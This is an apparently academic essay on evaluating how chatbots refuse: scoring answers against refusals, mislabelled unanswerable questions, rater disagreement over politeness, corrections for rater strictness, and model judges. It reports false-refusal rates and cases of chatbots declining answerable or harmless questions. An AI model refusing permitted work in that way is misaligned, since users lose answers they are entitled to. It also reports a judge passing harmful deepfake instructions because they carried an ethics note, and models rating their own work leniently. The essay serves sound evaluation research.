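Under this rule, a needless refusal scores as badly as an invented answer. A warranted refusal gets full marks even if it is rude, whereas an answer's score depends on its quality, so a stricter quality measure makes refusing more attractive. Suppose a chatbot thinks the passages contain the answer with probability q, and its answers typically score φ when they do. Answering scores qφ on average and refusing scores 1 − q, so answering is better when q is above 1 / (1 + φ). On answerable questions, GPT-4o averaged 0.82 for faithfulness but only 0.48 on a measure of word and meaning overlap with the references and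 passages. These averages put the threshold for answering at about 55 percent under the first measure and 68 percent under the second, so the same chatbot should be more cautious under the second, for a reason that wouldn't matter to a user.

The benchmark's small share of unanswerable questions also affects its overall scores. Llama 3.1 70B declined 44 percent of the unanswerable questions, more than twice as many as GPT-4o, but scored lower on overall faithfulness (0.69 against 0.75). It also declined too many answerable questions. If a quarter of the questions had been unanswerable, as the annotators' instructions suggested, the two models would have scored roughly the same.

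Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, removed this dependence by setting the weights themselves. Their joint score is

0.7 × share of answerable questions answered correctly + 0.3 × share of unanswerable requests handled acceptably

The weights do not depend on how many questions of each type the test contains. The researchers state that no weights suit every system and that users should choose their own. The choice can change which system scores higher. On one set of difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 30.2 percent correctly and handled 87.8 percent of the unanswerable requests acceptably, compared with 37.4 and 59.8 percent for GPT-4o. Claude scores higher with these weights, 47.5 to 44.1, but GPT-4o would score higher if correct answers had a weight above about 0.8.

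Two systems can have nearly the same joint score but need opposite improvements. Peng and colleagues tried several instructions for the same chatbot on an easier set of questions. With the default instructions, it answered 88.0 percent of the answerable questions correctly and handled 53.2 percent of the unanswerable requests acceptably. A much stricter version lowered the first figure to 74.8 percent and raised the second to 83.0 percent, but the joint score only moved from 77.6 to 77.3.

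The second part of the joint score is an average over six kinds of request, with 100 of each: vague requests, false assumptions, nonsense, requests for something like a photo from a text-only chatbot, unsafe requests, and questions outside the documents. GPT-4o handled 81 percent of the questions outside the documents acceptably on the easier set, but only 17 percent of the vague requests. An acceptable response to a vague request may be to refuse, ask for details or cover several possible meanings, while the chatbot should respond to a request for a photo by saying that it can't produce one. A library chatbot that receives dozens of vague questions a day and no requests for photos would also need different weights for these six kinds.

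*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports two error rates side by side. The false refusal rate is the share of answerable questions that a chatbot declines, and the missed refusal rate is the share of unanswerable questions that it answers. On the benchmark's 1,600 single-document questions, o4-mini had a false refusal rate of 17.8 percent and a missed refusal rate of 21.5 percent. GPT-4o had a false refusal rate of 62.8 percent. Its missed refusal rate is less certain, because the paper gives 4.3 percent in one place but elsewhere reports that GPT-4o declined 88.4 percent of the unanswerable questions, which would make the rate 11.6 percent.

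Models with fewer false refusals tended to have more missed refusals, with a correlation of −0.78. Seeing both rates lets readers distinguish a model that is better at spotting unanswerable questions from one that simply refuses more often.

Muhamed and colleagues also calculate a combined score, the plain average of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions. Weighting the two equally is a value judgement, and so is their definition of an accurate refusal, which requires the chatbot to pick the right reason out of six. GPT-4o chose the right reason for only 54.1 percent of its refusals. A refusal for the wrong reason scored zero, the same as an invented answer, although it would not have misled the user about the facts.

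The table applies all these rules to Systems A and B. It assumes that every answer to an answerable question is correct, with a quality score of 0.875 where one is needed. It also assumes that everything A says about unanswerable questions is false and that B always gives the right reason for a warranted refusal.

| Rule | A, 80% answerable | B, 80% answerable | A, 95% answerable | B, 95% answerable |
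|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TruthfulQA*: true | 80% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| *TruthfulQA*: true and informative | 80% | 60% | 95% | 71% |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Katsis and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Peng and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Muhamed and colleagues: combined score | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Muhamed and colleagues: false refusals | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
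| Muhamed and colleagues: missed refusals | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With 80 percent answerable questions, A can win, lose or draw. Only the last two rows describe what the systems do without weighting their mistakes. Answers and refusals can share a score if the evaluator publishes the rates in those rows next to it and explains the weights, for example how many needless refusals are as bad as one invented answer. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether one chatbot is better or just suits the evaluator's priorities.

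### When the answerability label is wrong

Every rule that rewards warranted refusals depends on correct labels for which questions are answerable, and so do separate error rates. In the human evaluation of *CLAPNQ*, a search program found relevant passages for 5 of the 10 questions labeled unanswerable and found none for 4 of the 40 labeled answerable.

The original annotators had judged whether each question had an answer on one particular Wikipedia page, and for the questions in this evaluation, all five had to agree that it didn't. But the search program could choose from about 179,000 passages on more than 4,000 pages. Some of the other pages had relevant information, so some questions labeled unanswerable could be answered in the test, even though that label was right for the original page. Whether a question is answerable depends on the documents available, so the evaluator has to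 check the label again whenever the documents change.

Wrong labels can lower a good chatbot's score. The small model that Rosenthal and colleagues had trained declined 86.8 percent of the unanswerable test questions when it saw a passage from the original page, but only 45.9 percent when it saw the search program's passages. Wrong labels could explain the entire drop. If half of the questions had become answerable, and the model answered all of those while declining the others as often as before, it would have declined 43.4 percent. Whether wrong labels do explain the drop is uncertain, because ten questions are a tiny sample and the true share of wrong labels could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 percent.

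The same labels may make a chatbot that refuses too much look better than it is. Another version of the model, trained on search results, declined 81 percent of the questions labelled unanswerable, but it answered only slightly more than half of the answerable ones.

Questions that researchers create to be unanswerable also have label errors. For *RefusalBench*, language models altered questions that chatbots could answer, or the passages that came with them, for instance by adding a contradiction. Mild changes were supposed to leave a question answerable and stronger ones to make it unanswerable. An expert checked 180 altered questions from each of the benchmark's two parts and rejected about 7 percent in one and 12 percent in the other. Some of the rejected questions may have had the right label but failed on another criterion, such as grammar. Three of the researchers behind the joint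 score checked their own generated requests and found that 92 percent fitted the intended category.

An evaluator can find many wrong labels by checking responses that conflict with them. Yang and colleagues had auditors recheck questions on which simple systems disagreed with the recorded answer, which led to changes in another 2 percent of the answers. The same method works for answerability. If a chatbot answers a question labelled unanswerable, a rater checks whether the documents support the answer, and if they do, the evaluator corrects the label and rescores every chatbot. Refusals of questions labelled answerable need the same check, because otherwise the corrections would only help chatbots that answer.

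*CRAG* itself avoids the problem by giving every refusal a 0. *CRAG* estimates that the top five web pages contain the answer to only about 69 percent of the questions, so many refusals in the part of the test that uses five pages may be warranted, but they score the same as unwarranted ones.

### Questions with half an answer

Suppose a user asks for a library's weekend hours, but the library's notice lists only Saturday's. The question can only be partly answered, so the best response gives the Saturday hours and says that the Sunday hours are missing. A chatbot that refused entirely would withhold the Saturday hours, which are useful to the user, and it could only answer in full by making up the Sunday hours.

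The published rules treat these responses differently. Under the *CRAG* instructions, the half answer would probably be rated acceptable and get 0.5, because it is accurate but incomplete. The refusal would get 0, and an answer with an invented Sunday time would get −1. Under the *MTRAG* rule, the refusal also gets 0, but the other two responses get the usual quality score. The rule gives no separate credit for admitting what is missing, so any penalty for the invented time has to come from the quality score.

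Partly answerable questions seem to be hard for chatbots. GPT-4o's automatic faithfulness score fell from 0.82 on fully answerable questions to 0.53 on partly answerable ones. The reference responses' score also fell, from 0.88 to 0.71, so the measure itself may be poorly suited to these questions.

Careful people can also make mistakes. One *MTRAG* user asks how many films the comic-book character Doctor Strange appears in. The human-written reference response rightly says that it has no exact count, but the films it then lists include "The Amazing Spider-Man", which in the passage is a comic. GPT-4o listed a real film that the passages don't mention.

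A partly answerable question is easier to rate if the evaluator splits it up. The weekend question becomes an answerable question about Saturday and an unanswerable one about Sunday, and each part of the response then fits one of the four cases. A response that answers correctly about Saturday and declines to answer about Sunday gets credit for a correct answer and a warranted refusal. The evaluator should still count it as one response when calculating margins of error, because the two parts aren't independent. Splitting doesn't suit questions such as "How many films?", which has a single answer that a partial list can only substitute for.

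### How many refusals to rate

Many human evaluations contain too few unanswerable questions to support any conclusion about refusals. Katsis and colleagues had people rate 159 tasks, of which at most seven were unanswerable. With seven questions, a single response changes the refusal rate by 14 percentage points. If a chatbot declined none of them, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for its true refusal rate would still extend to 41 percent.

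About 100 unanswerable questions are enough to estimate a refusal rate to within ten percentage points. If only 7 percent of the questions in a test are unanswerable, an evaluator who picks questions at random would have to rate around 1,500 responses to include 100 unanswerable questions. An evaluator who deliberately chooses 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, and scores the two groups separately, has to rate only 200. Measuring the quality of refusals may take more unanswerable questions, because raters can judge the politeness of a refusal only when the chatbot refuses. If a chatbot declines 20 percent of 100 unanswerable questions, raters have just 20 warranted refusals to judge.

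Using equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions makes the test unlike real use, but anyone who knows the real mix can correct for that afterwards. If 90 percent of the questions visitors ask a library's chatbot are answerable, the library can use the separate scores to calculate that System A would average 4.15 and System B 3.76. It couldn't calculate those averages from a pooled mean of 3.80 or 3.90.

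## When raters disagree about a refusal, is it error or a difference of standards?

Suppose a user asks a library's chatbot, "How do I switch off the alarm on the back door?" It replies, "I'm afraid that would be quite risky, so I'd rather not go into it. The front desk opens at 9 a.m. and can help with anything to do with the building." Two careful raters could disagree about whether this refusal is polite, clear or suitable, even if neither misread it.

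One rater gives the refusal a 4 for politeness because it starts with "I'm afraid" and ends with an offer of help. The other gives it a 2 because the warning about risk implies that the user had bad intentions, and would have preferred a plain "I can't help with alarms".

Raters can also disagree about whether a refusal is clear, though clarity looks more objective. If a chatbot says "I'd rather not", one rater may think the user will see at once that no instructions are coming, while another thinks it sounds like a preference that the user could talk the chatbot out of. Raters may also differ over how strong the word "quite" is. Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, asked 49 people in Britain and the United States how strongly they understood phrases such as "quite difficult". British participants took "quite" to be weaker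 than Americans did, specifically before negative words. The difference remained when a narrator used the word instead of one character speaking to another, so the two groups seem to give it different meanings, not just make different allowances for politeness. A British user may therefore read "quite risky" as a mild caution and an American as a serious warning.

Whether the refusal is suitable depends on who is asking, which the transcript doesn't show. A rater who imagines a burglar will approve of the refusal, while one who imagines a caretaker with the alarm ringing will call it needless and may also mark it down for politeness.

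### Where the different scores come from

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* distinguishes noise from signal in such disagreements. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts lapses of attention and unclear guidelines as noise, which an evaluator should fix. Disagreement is signal if the task requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and the evaluator should then record and study it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, sorts the causes into those in the data, the task and the annotators, and warns that they interact. For refusals, at least five causes matter:

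- The anchors are vague. The guideline doesn't tell raters whether a warning makes a refusal less polite.
- A rater is careless, and skims past the offer of help at the end.
- A rater is strict or lenient about everything, and hardly ever gives a 5 or a 2.
- Raters have different norms of politeness. One hears tact where another hears evasion.
- Raters disagree about whether the request deserved a refusal at all.

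Any of these could turn a 4 into a 2, so an evaluator can't identify the cause from one pair of scores. Side-by-side comparisons have the same problem. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that refusals were a frequent cause of disagreement over which response was better, including when both responses were refusals. Annotators also disagreed about how much detail they wanted, which matters for refusals because some are one line and others fill a page.

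### Two annotators and fifty responses

Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, encountered this problem when they tried to make chatbots refuse dangerous requests more supportively. They chose five areas: suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. They designed a four-part refusal based on methods such as psychological first aid. The chatbot declines kindly, suggests a calming or self-help step, refers the user to a suitable service and closes with a short supportive message. They instructed Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available model, to refuse this way, and also trained a version of it on 7,019 example refusals.

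Raters scored the responses on four criteria. They marked yes or no for whether the chatbot refused and whether it pointed to a helpline or other resource. They rated psychological grounding and relevance on scales from 1 to 5, defining only the endpoints. For psychological grounding, 1 meant a "generic blunt refusal" and 5 meant a coherent, well-executed strategy throughout. For relevance, 1 meant completely generic and 5 meant fully adapted to the user's situation.

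A doctoral student in psychology and a student of business informatics independently rated the same 50 responses to 25 requests. Each request was answered once under a minimal instruction and once under the PsychoSafe instructions, and the students didn't know which responses came from which. The table shows how well they agreed, along with the scores from the main test on 500 requests, which a language model graded.

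| Criterion | Kappa between the two annotators | Minimal instruction | PsychoSafe instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.85 | 90.6% yes | 96.0% yes |
| Psychological grounding | 0.20 | 3.38 | 4.56 |
| External references | 0.89 | 64.8% yes | 95.2% yes |
| Relevance | 0.29 | 3.90 | 4.52 |

The annotators agreed closely on what the refusals contained but poorly on how good they were. Unweighted kappa exaggerates this contrast because it counts near misses on the two scales as full disagreements, but Barmina and colleagues conclude that the two scaled criteria are subjective even among people.

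One annotator gave the lowest or nearly the lowest grounding score to some short refusals that were mainly a safety statement and a list of resources. The paper numbers its annotators inconsistently, but its discussion of agreement implies that this was the psychology student.

That student has a good case, because "generic blunt refusal" fairly describes two lines and a phone number, and the phone number already earns credit under external references. But a rater who gave the same refusal a 3 or a 4 could also defend that score. One of the methods behind PsychoSafe is called Question, Persuade, Refer, so a referral can be part of a recognised psychological strategy. The guideline doesn't settle which score is right. The psychology student had reviewed the criteria before the rating began, so unfamiliarity with them can't easily explain the low scores.

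Barmina and colleagues report how far each annotator's average was from the language model's. By those figures, the psychology student's scores averaged 0.38 points lower than the other student's for grounding and 0.10 points lower for relevance. Over 50 responses, the grounding gap totals 19 points. Nearly all of it could come from about six short refusals that the psychology student scored 1 and the other student scored 4, which would suggest that the two had different standards for short refusals. It could equally come from one-point differences on 19 assorted responses, which would suggest that the psychology student was stricter in general. Publishing the individual scores would show which explanation is right.

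The disagreement matters more for single refusals than for the study's main result. The overall score averages the four criteria on a scale from 0 to 100, so a three-point difference on grounding changes one response's score by almost 19 points. The average difference of 0.38 changes the overall score by only 2.4 points, while the PsychoSafe instructions raised it by 20, from 71.9 to 92.0.

Barmina and colleagues suspect that their annotators judged refusals against general psychological theory, and that the one with psychological training did so more. Many of the requests were a single short sentence, which gave the chatbot little to respond to. A rater could mark a reply down for lacking depth, or accept it as reasonable given what the user had revealed. The researchers do not settle which standard is better. They deliberately chose one annotator with training and one who resembled an ordinary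 user, but with only one of each, it is impossible to tell whether psychologists and lay people differ in general or only these two students do.

Raters also need to consider the request, because even a warm refusal with a correct helpline number would be unsuitable if the model had misread what the user was asking. The trained version of the model refused or gave resources almost every time, but its relevance score was only 3.37. It sometimes treated factual or harmless questions as a crisis, and sometimes answered victims or witnesses as if they were planning the violence themselves.

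### Politeness by age, race and country

With hundreds of raters, an evaluator can start to compare groups instead of individuals. For the POPQUORN dataset, Pei and Jurgens (*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, 2023) recruited 506 people, matched to the US population by sex, age and race, to rate the politeness of 3,718 work emails from 1 to 5. Each email got about seven ratings. Some emails came from the archives of the energy company Enron, and the rest were versions that other participants had rewritten to sound more polite.

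Individual raters often disagreed about how polite an email was (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.43). But they shared some idea of politeness, because the rewritten emails averaged 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the originals averaged 2.8. Pei and Jurgens then estimated how scores differed between groups of raters who saw the same emails. In a separate task, 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were, also from 1 to 5.

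| Raters | Compared with | Politeness of emails | Offensiveness of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Asian | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| White | Asian | +0.06 | −0.10 |
| Aged 25–29 | Aged 18–25 | +0.29 | −0.19 |
| Aged 60–64 | Aged 18–25 | +0.25 | +0.31 |
| Graduate degree | High school | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Women | Men | −0.04 | −0.02 (not significant) |

Pei and Jurgens argue that on subjective tasks such differences are valid views, not mistakes. Their figures support this better for some groups than for others. Raters aged 25 to 29 found emails more polite and comments less offensive than the youngest raters did, so they seem to have read both more charitably. Black raters gave higher scores than Asian raters on both tasks. That may reflect different norms for emails and insults, but a habit of choosing higher numbers would produce the same pattern.

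Some of the differences may also be less certain than they look. The statistical model, as the paper describes it, allows for differences between emails but not between individual raters, each of whom scored about 50 emails. If 65 of the raters were Black and 30 were Asian, and raters' personal strictness had a standard deviation of half a point, the difference between the two groups' averages would have a standard error of at least 0.11, not the reported 0.03. A gap of 0.19 could then easily be due to chance.

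Two groups of raters may differ because one misreads refusals more often, so a difference between groups doesn't prove that both are right. In another part of the project, participants answered questions about short passages, and their accuracy varied with age and education even though the task was largely objective.

The gaps are also fairly small. The largest is about 0.3 points, whereas rewriting the emails raised their scores by 0.8. Knowing a rater's age and education is little help in predicting how that person will score a particular refusal.

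Differences between cultures can be much larger. Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (*We Politely Insist*, 2025) studied taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often say the opposite of what they mean. If a taxi driver in Iran says "Be my guest this time", the passenger should insist on paying. Warmly accepting the offer would be rude under taarof, though it would be polite by many other standards.

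The researchers wrote 100 role-play scenarios, taking the expected behaviour from academic and cultural sources, and used GPT-4 to generate variations. They gave 30 scenarios from the full set of 450 to 33 people. When the scenario called for taarof, native Persian speakers behaved as expected 81.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.0 percent for people who grew up with Persian as a heritage language and 42.3 percent for non-Iranians. Native speakers also agreed with each other more (88 percent) than members of the other groups did (76 percent). If the norm is real, we would expect higher agreement within a group that knows it, although each group had only 11 people.

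An automatic politeness classifier labelled 84.5 percent of the responses from Llama 3, one of the language models in the study, as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent met Persian expectations when taarof was expected. Similarly, raters from one country might agree closely that a chatbot's refusals are polite, and the evaluator would have no sign that users elsewhere find them brusque.

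### Taking a rater's strictness out of the score

A strict rater can make one chatbot look worse than another even if both chatbots' refusals are equally good. Suppose a lenient rater gives every refusal a 4 and a strict rater gives every refusal a 3. If the lenient rater scores 80 percent of chatbot A's refusals and 20 percent of chatbot B's, and the strict rater scores the rest, A averages 3.8 and B averages 3.2.

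| | From the lenient rater | From the strict rater | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% × 4 | 20% × 3 | 3.8 |
| System B | 20% × 4 | 80% × 3 | 3.2 |

The gap of 0.6 comes entirely from which raters scored which system's answers. The simplest remedy, which Manning and colleagues used, is to give each rater the same share of every system's output. Both systems would then average 3.5. If the ratings already exist, the evaluator can try to estimate each rater's strictness and adjust the scores for it.

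The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It describes how likely a rater is to give a score of k instead of the next lower score, k − 1:

log (P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold

Each refusal has a quality, each rater has a severity, and each rating item has a difficulty. High scores may be harder to get for "useful" than for "clear", for example. Each step up the scale also has its own threshold, so going from 4 to 5 can be harder than going from 3 to 4.

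If a refusal has a quality of 1, the item has a difficulty of 0.5, and the threshold for the step from 3 to 4 is 0.5, these values cancel out and the log-odds depend only on the rater's severity. A lenient rater with a severity of −1 has log-odds of 1 and would choose 4 over 3 about 73 percent of the time. For the same refusal, a strict rater with a severity of 1 has log-odds of −1 and would choose 4 over 3 about 27 percent of the time.

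A computer can estimate all these values together from the scores, but only if the raters score some of the same refusals. If the lenient rater scored only A's refusals and the strict rater scored only B's, A's higher scores could equally well mean that A is better or that its rater is more lenient. If both raters also score a shared set of refusals, the lenient rater's extra point on those can only come from the rater.

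Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, recommend such overlap, with three to five ratings for each response. They applied the Rasch model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI collected for summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 19 sources, including people and language models, on a scale from 1 to 7. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale, which makes good and bad summaries look more alike.

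T5 had the highest average score of the language models, but after the correction, two models trained on human feedback moved above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages could lead a developer to choose the wrong system.

Strictness may not explain so large a change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so their strictness should already have largely cancelled out of the averages. The researchers also fitted the model separately for each source, because they couldn't estimate one for all the sources together. They don't explain how they put the results on one scale, so some of the new order may come from the fitting. They call the study a proof of concept, and it is better evidence that raters differ in strictness than that the corrected ranking is correct.

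The basic model also assumes that a strict rater is equally strict about everything. The psychology student in the PsychoSafe study may have been strict only about short refusals. The model would then estimate a mild general severity and raise all of that student's scores a little. This would raise the scores for long refusals unnecessarily and still leave those for short refusals low. The student's stricter standard for short refusals would be counted as error.

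Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, check for this by adding a term for each combination of rater and item, which is zero if the rater is as severe on that item as on the others. Their raters were nine language models that scored social media comments on ten items about hate speech, and a "severe" rater was one that was slow to call a comment hateful. Of the 90 terms, 30 differed significantly from zero, as did 82 of the 126 terms for combinations of rater and the group a comment attacked. The same terms can be fitted to people's ratings, and the paper cites earlier work in which raters labelled comments differently if they identified with the group targeted. For refusals, an evaluator could add a term for each combination of rater and type of refusal, such as short or long.

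The thresholds also help show whether a scale works, because each step up should be harder than the one before. The hate speech items were originally designed for people, and the item on genocide had five options until its creators found that human raters' thresholds were out of order and cut it to two. When the nine language models used five options for the item on violence, their thresholds were also out of order, although Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758. So raters can agree well even when the middle points of the scale mean very little.

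Raters still disagree considerably after adjusting for how strict each one is. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted a Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries on a five-point scale. The scores typically differed from the model's predictions by about 0.9 points. The model predicts about as much scatter from chance, so these differences aren't evidence of hidden standards. But their size varied by criterion. Coherence scores differed from the predictions by more than the overall median in 57 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent for relevance. Cong and colleagues warn that such differences can come from disagreement about a particular text or from a model that fits badly. An evaluator can use them to choose which refusals to reread, but still has to find out why the raters disagreed.

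### Tighten the guideline or keep the spread

Some evaluators respond to disagreement by rewriting the guideline until the raters agree. A score should depend on the refusal, not on who rated it, and a developer can't act on a 3 that means something different to each rater. The study by Li and colleagues shows that detailed rules can bring two coders to near-perfect agreement.

Tightening can also improve the question. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a human coder checked a language model's labels on 100 replies to users with suicidal thoughts. One item covered whether a reply asked what was stopping the user from getting help. The coder noticed that some replies guessed at the obstacle instead of asking, for instance by assuring the user that a service was free. The researchers then split the item in two to separate asking from guessing.

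An evaluator who keeps only the items raters agree on will end up with the things that are easiest to spot. In the same study, the researchers analysed only the items on which the coder and the language model reached a kappa above 0.60. They therefore dropped the item on whether a reply accepted the user's wish to talk only to the chatbot, where kappa was 0.28. That item was surely one of the most interesting in a study of what chatbots do when users turn down other help.

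Strict rules can also make raters agree without resolving their difference of standards. If the guideline states that any warning about risk makes a refusal impolite, raters from every country will mark the library chatbot down for giving one, even though some users will still like such warnings.

Others, including Pei and Jurgens, would keep the disagreement and show where it comes from. An average politeness rating of 3 could mean that everyone found a refusal acceptable, or that half the raters gave it a 1 and half a 5. A developer should reconsider the wording only in the second case. If the 1s come mostly from older raters, or from raters in one country, the developer also knows whom to ask about better wording.

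But an evaluator who keeps every score also keeps the careless ones, and can easily mistake them for a difference of standards. Reporting by group also requires many raters. Suppose again that personal strictness has a standard deviation of half a point. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points between two groups, an evaluator needs about 44 raters in each, even if each person scores enough refusals for other noise to average out. The developer also still has to choose one wording for everyone, unless the chatbot can refuse different users in different ways.

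Groups of raters needn't be demographic. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* describes a model for labels of racist texts that clusters annotators by how they labelled and gives every text a separate score for each cluster. This suits refusals, because raters who dislike being lectured may have little else in common. An evaluator still can't tell from the model whether the raters in a cluster share a standard or a misunderstanding of the instructions.

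The choice between these approaches should depend on the item. Whether a refusal gives a reason depends on the text, so raters who disagree about it need a better rule. Politeness depends partly on the reader, and so does clarity when it depends on words like "quite". For these items, the evaluator should fix obvious gaps in the anchors and then report the spread of scores. The organisation that runs the chatbot has to decide whether the request deserved a refusal, and raters who are scoring the wording should be told the decision. If they think it was wrong, they can say so in a separate item instead of lowering the politeness score.

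### Three ways to find out

An evaluator can have the same people rate some refusals again after a few weeks, in a new order and without seeing their old scores. If a rater gives the library chatbot's refusal a 2 and later a 4, the 2 probably did not reflect a firm standard. The translation judges in the study by Callison-Burch and colleagues often changed their own scores. An evaluator needs to know how often this happens before drawing strong conclusions from differences between raters.

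Carelessness doesn't explain every changed score. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that raters may judge differently when stress or distressing material has worn them down, but they have no data yet. If they are right, the scores of a whole team that spends its shift reading about self-harm could drift in the same direction, and agreement between its members would stay high. Scheduling the repeat ratings after a different kind of work would help.

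Another test is to revise the anchors for half the raters and have everyone score new refusals. The other half keep the old anchors because scores may also converge through practice. If agreement rises only in the group with the new anchors, the old wording was causing disagreement. However, those raters may just be following the new rule, so the evaluator should also ask how polite they personally found each refusal. If their guideline scores converge but their personal scores don't, they still have different standards.

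The remaining test is to compare groups of raters, after using questions with known answers to exclude those who weren't paying attention. If the groups have different standards, disagreement should be larger between groups than within them, and the difference should reappear with new raters from the same groups.

| Cause of the disagreement | Same people rate again | Anchors revised | Groups compared |
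|---|---|---|---|
| Vague anchors | Scores often change | Scores converge | Little difference, unless groups read the wording differently |
| Carelessness | Scores often change | Little effect | Little difference, unless one group hurried |
| A strict rater | Low again on everything | Partial effect | Little difference if each group is large |
| Norms of politeness | Low again on the same kind of refusal | Guideline scores converge, personal ones don't | Clear difference |
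| Views on the request | Low again on the same kind of request | Scores converge once raters know which requests to refuse | Possible difference, for example between experts and users |

A rater may give consistently low scores because they are strict or because they hold a firm view of politeness. A single column of scores isn't enough to distinguish the two, so the evaluator has to look at which refusals scored low.

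The simplest check on the short refusals in the PsychoSafe study would be to have both students score them again. If the psychology student still gave them a 1, the researchers could add an anchor specifying whether a list of helplines counts as a psychological strategy. If the two students then agreed when applying the guideline but still differed in their personal views, it would be worth recruiting a few dozen raters with psychological training, and as many without, to learn whether the difference is typical of the profession or particular to one student.

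## Can a language model replace the raters?

A model judge is a language model that scores or labels responses in place of a rater. Its main attractions are speed and low cost. Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 apply their refusal labels to 3,200 responses, while their human coders labelled 100. In *SORRY-Bench*, the researchers took about 26 seconds to mark whether each response was a refusal. At that speed, one person would need about 23 hours to mark 3,200 responses. A model judge also spares people from reading threats and hate speech all day, and the evaluator can give it the same instructions again next year.

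The case against model judges is that evaluators can only check them against human ratings, which are often unreliable. If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.5, a judge that scored every refusal correctly would correlate with them at only 0.71, the square root of 0.5, and with the average of three such raters at 0.87. A mediocre correlation may therefore be due to unreliable raters. Errors that the raters share are worse, because a judge that misses the same confident falsehoods as the raters will look accurate.

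Model judges are also less repeatable than they seem. Sunkavalli had 12 models grade student essays and compared older and newer versions of the same models. All five version changes altered how harsh the grades were, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One model became unavailable halfway through the study.

### Whether the chatbot refused

Model judges do best on the simplest question, which is whether a response is a refusal. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three small safety models to label responses as refusals or non-refusals by majority vote. To check the panel, three of the researchers independently labelled 50 responses, half of which the panel had labelled as refusals.

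| | Most people: refusal | Most people: not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Panel: refusal | 20 | 5 |
| Panel: not a refusal | 0 | 25 |

On this item, the panel was about as good as another human rater. It matched the human majority on 45 of 50 responses (90 percent, 95 percent confidence interval 79 to 96 percent, kappa 0.80). It agreed with each person 88 to 90 percent of the time, while pairs of people agreed 82 to 90 percent.

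In all five errors, however, the panel called a response a refusal when the human majority did not. It labeled half of the sample refusals, compared with 40 percent for the human majority. The human raters split two to one on each of the five, and the panel got all 39 unanimous cases right. In two of the five, the chatbot had declined a request about something fictional, such as Sherlock Holmes's medical records. The written guidelines told raters not to count a response as a refusal if it said the request was impossible, so these two cases depend on a rule that other evaluators might not adopt. One of the three models, WildGuard, matched the human majority on 48 responses by itself, so adding two more judges didn't help here.

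Katsis and colleagues used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, to detect whether a response said "I don't know" in full or in part. It was over 97 percent accurate on the 477 responses from their human evaluation. This doesn't show that it did better than Howard's panel, because most of those responses were answers. If only 20 had been refusals, a detector that never reported one would have been right 96 percent of the time. An evaluator also needs to know how many of the real refusals the detector found, and how many of the refusals it reported were real.

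A judge can also accept a harmful response because it includes a warning. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a request in Telugu for ways to run a deepfake advertising campaign without the permission of the person shown. One of the two chatbots tested gave step-by-step instructions followed by a short section on ethics, and the judge accepted the response because it discussed ethics. Both chatbots had refused the English version, so checking only the English responses would have missed the problem.

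### Faithfulness and overall quality

Katsis and colleagues also compared several automatic measures with their raters' preferences between responses. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure's scores and the human win rate.

| Automatic measure | Correlation with human win rate |
|---|---|
| Four model judges, which see a reference answer | 0.33 |
| Overlap in words and meaning with the reference answer and passages | 0.24 |
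| Model judge of faithfulness, without a reference answer | 0.01 |
| Model judge of relevance, without a reference answer | −0.03 |
| Model judge of overall quality, without a reference answer | −0.17 |

The best result, a correlation of 0.33, came from four judges that scored each response from 1 to 10, with the median as the final score. That figure may be too high, because the correlations seem to include the reference answers, which people preferred and which score very well when compared with themselves. The judge of overall quality did worst, and Katsis and colleagues found that it favoured machine-written text.

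The faithfulness judge's scores did follow the human scores for faithfulness. The judge looks useless in this table because faithfulness didn't decide which response people preferred. Across six automatic measures, correlations with human scores on answerable questions ranged from 0.27 to 0.69 for faithfulness and from 0.11 to 0.42 for naturalness. The human naturalness scores hardly varied, so there was little for any measure to predict.

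One of the four judges, Llama 3.1 405B, had also written some of the responses, and models can be lenient with their own work. For *RefusalBench*, Muhamed and colleagues used four models both to write altered test questions and to check them. On the single-document part, the models approved 91 percent of their own questions on average and 82 percent of each other's. On the harder part, Amazon's Nova-Pro approved 98.5 percent of its own questions, while the other models approved 55.5 percent of them. Claude 4 Sonnet approved fewer of its own questions than the other models did, so an evaluator can't correct for this bias by subtracting a fixed amount from every judge's ratings of its own work.

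### Suitability and tone

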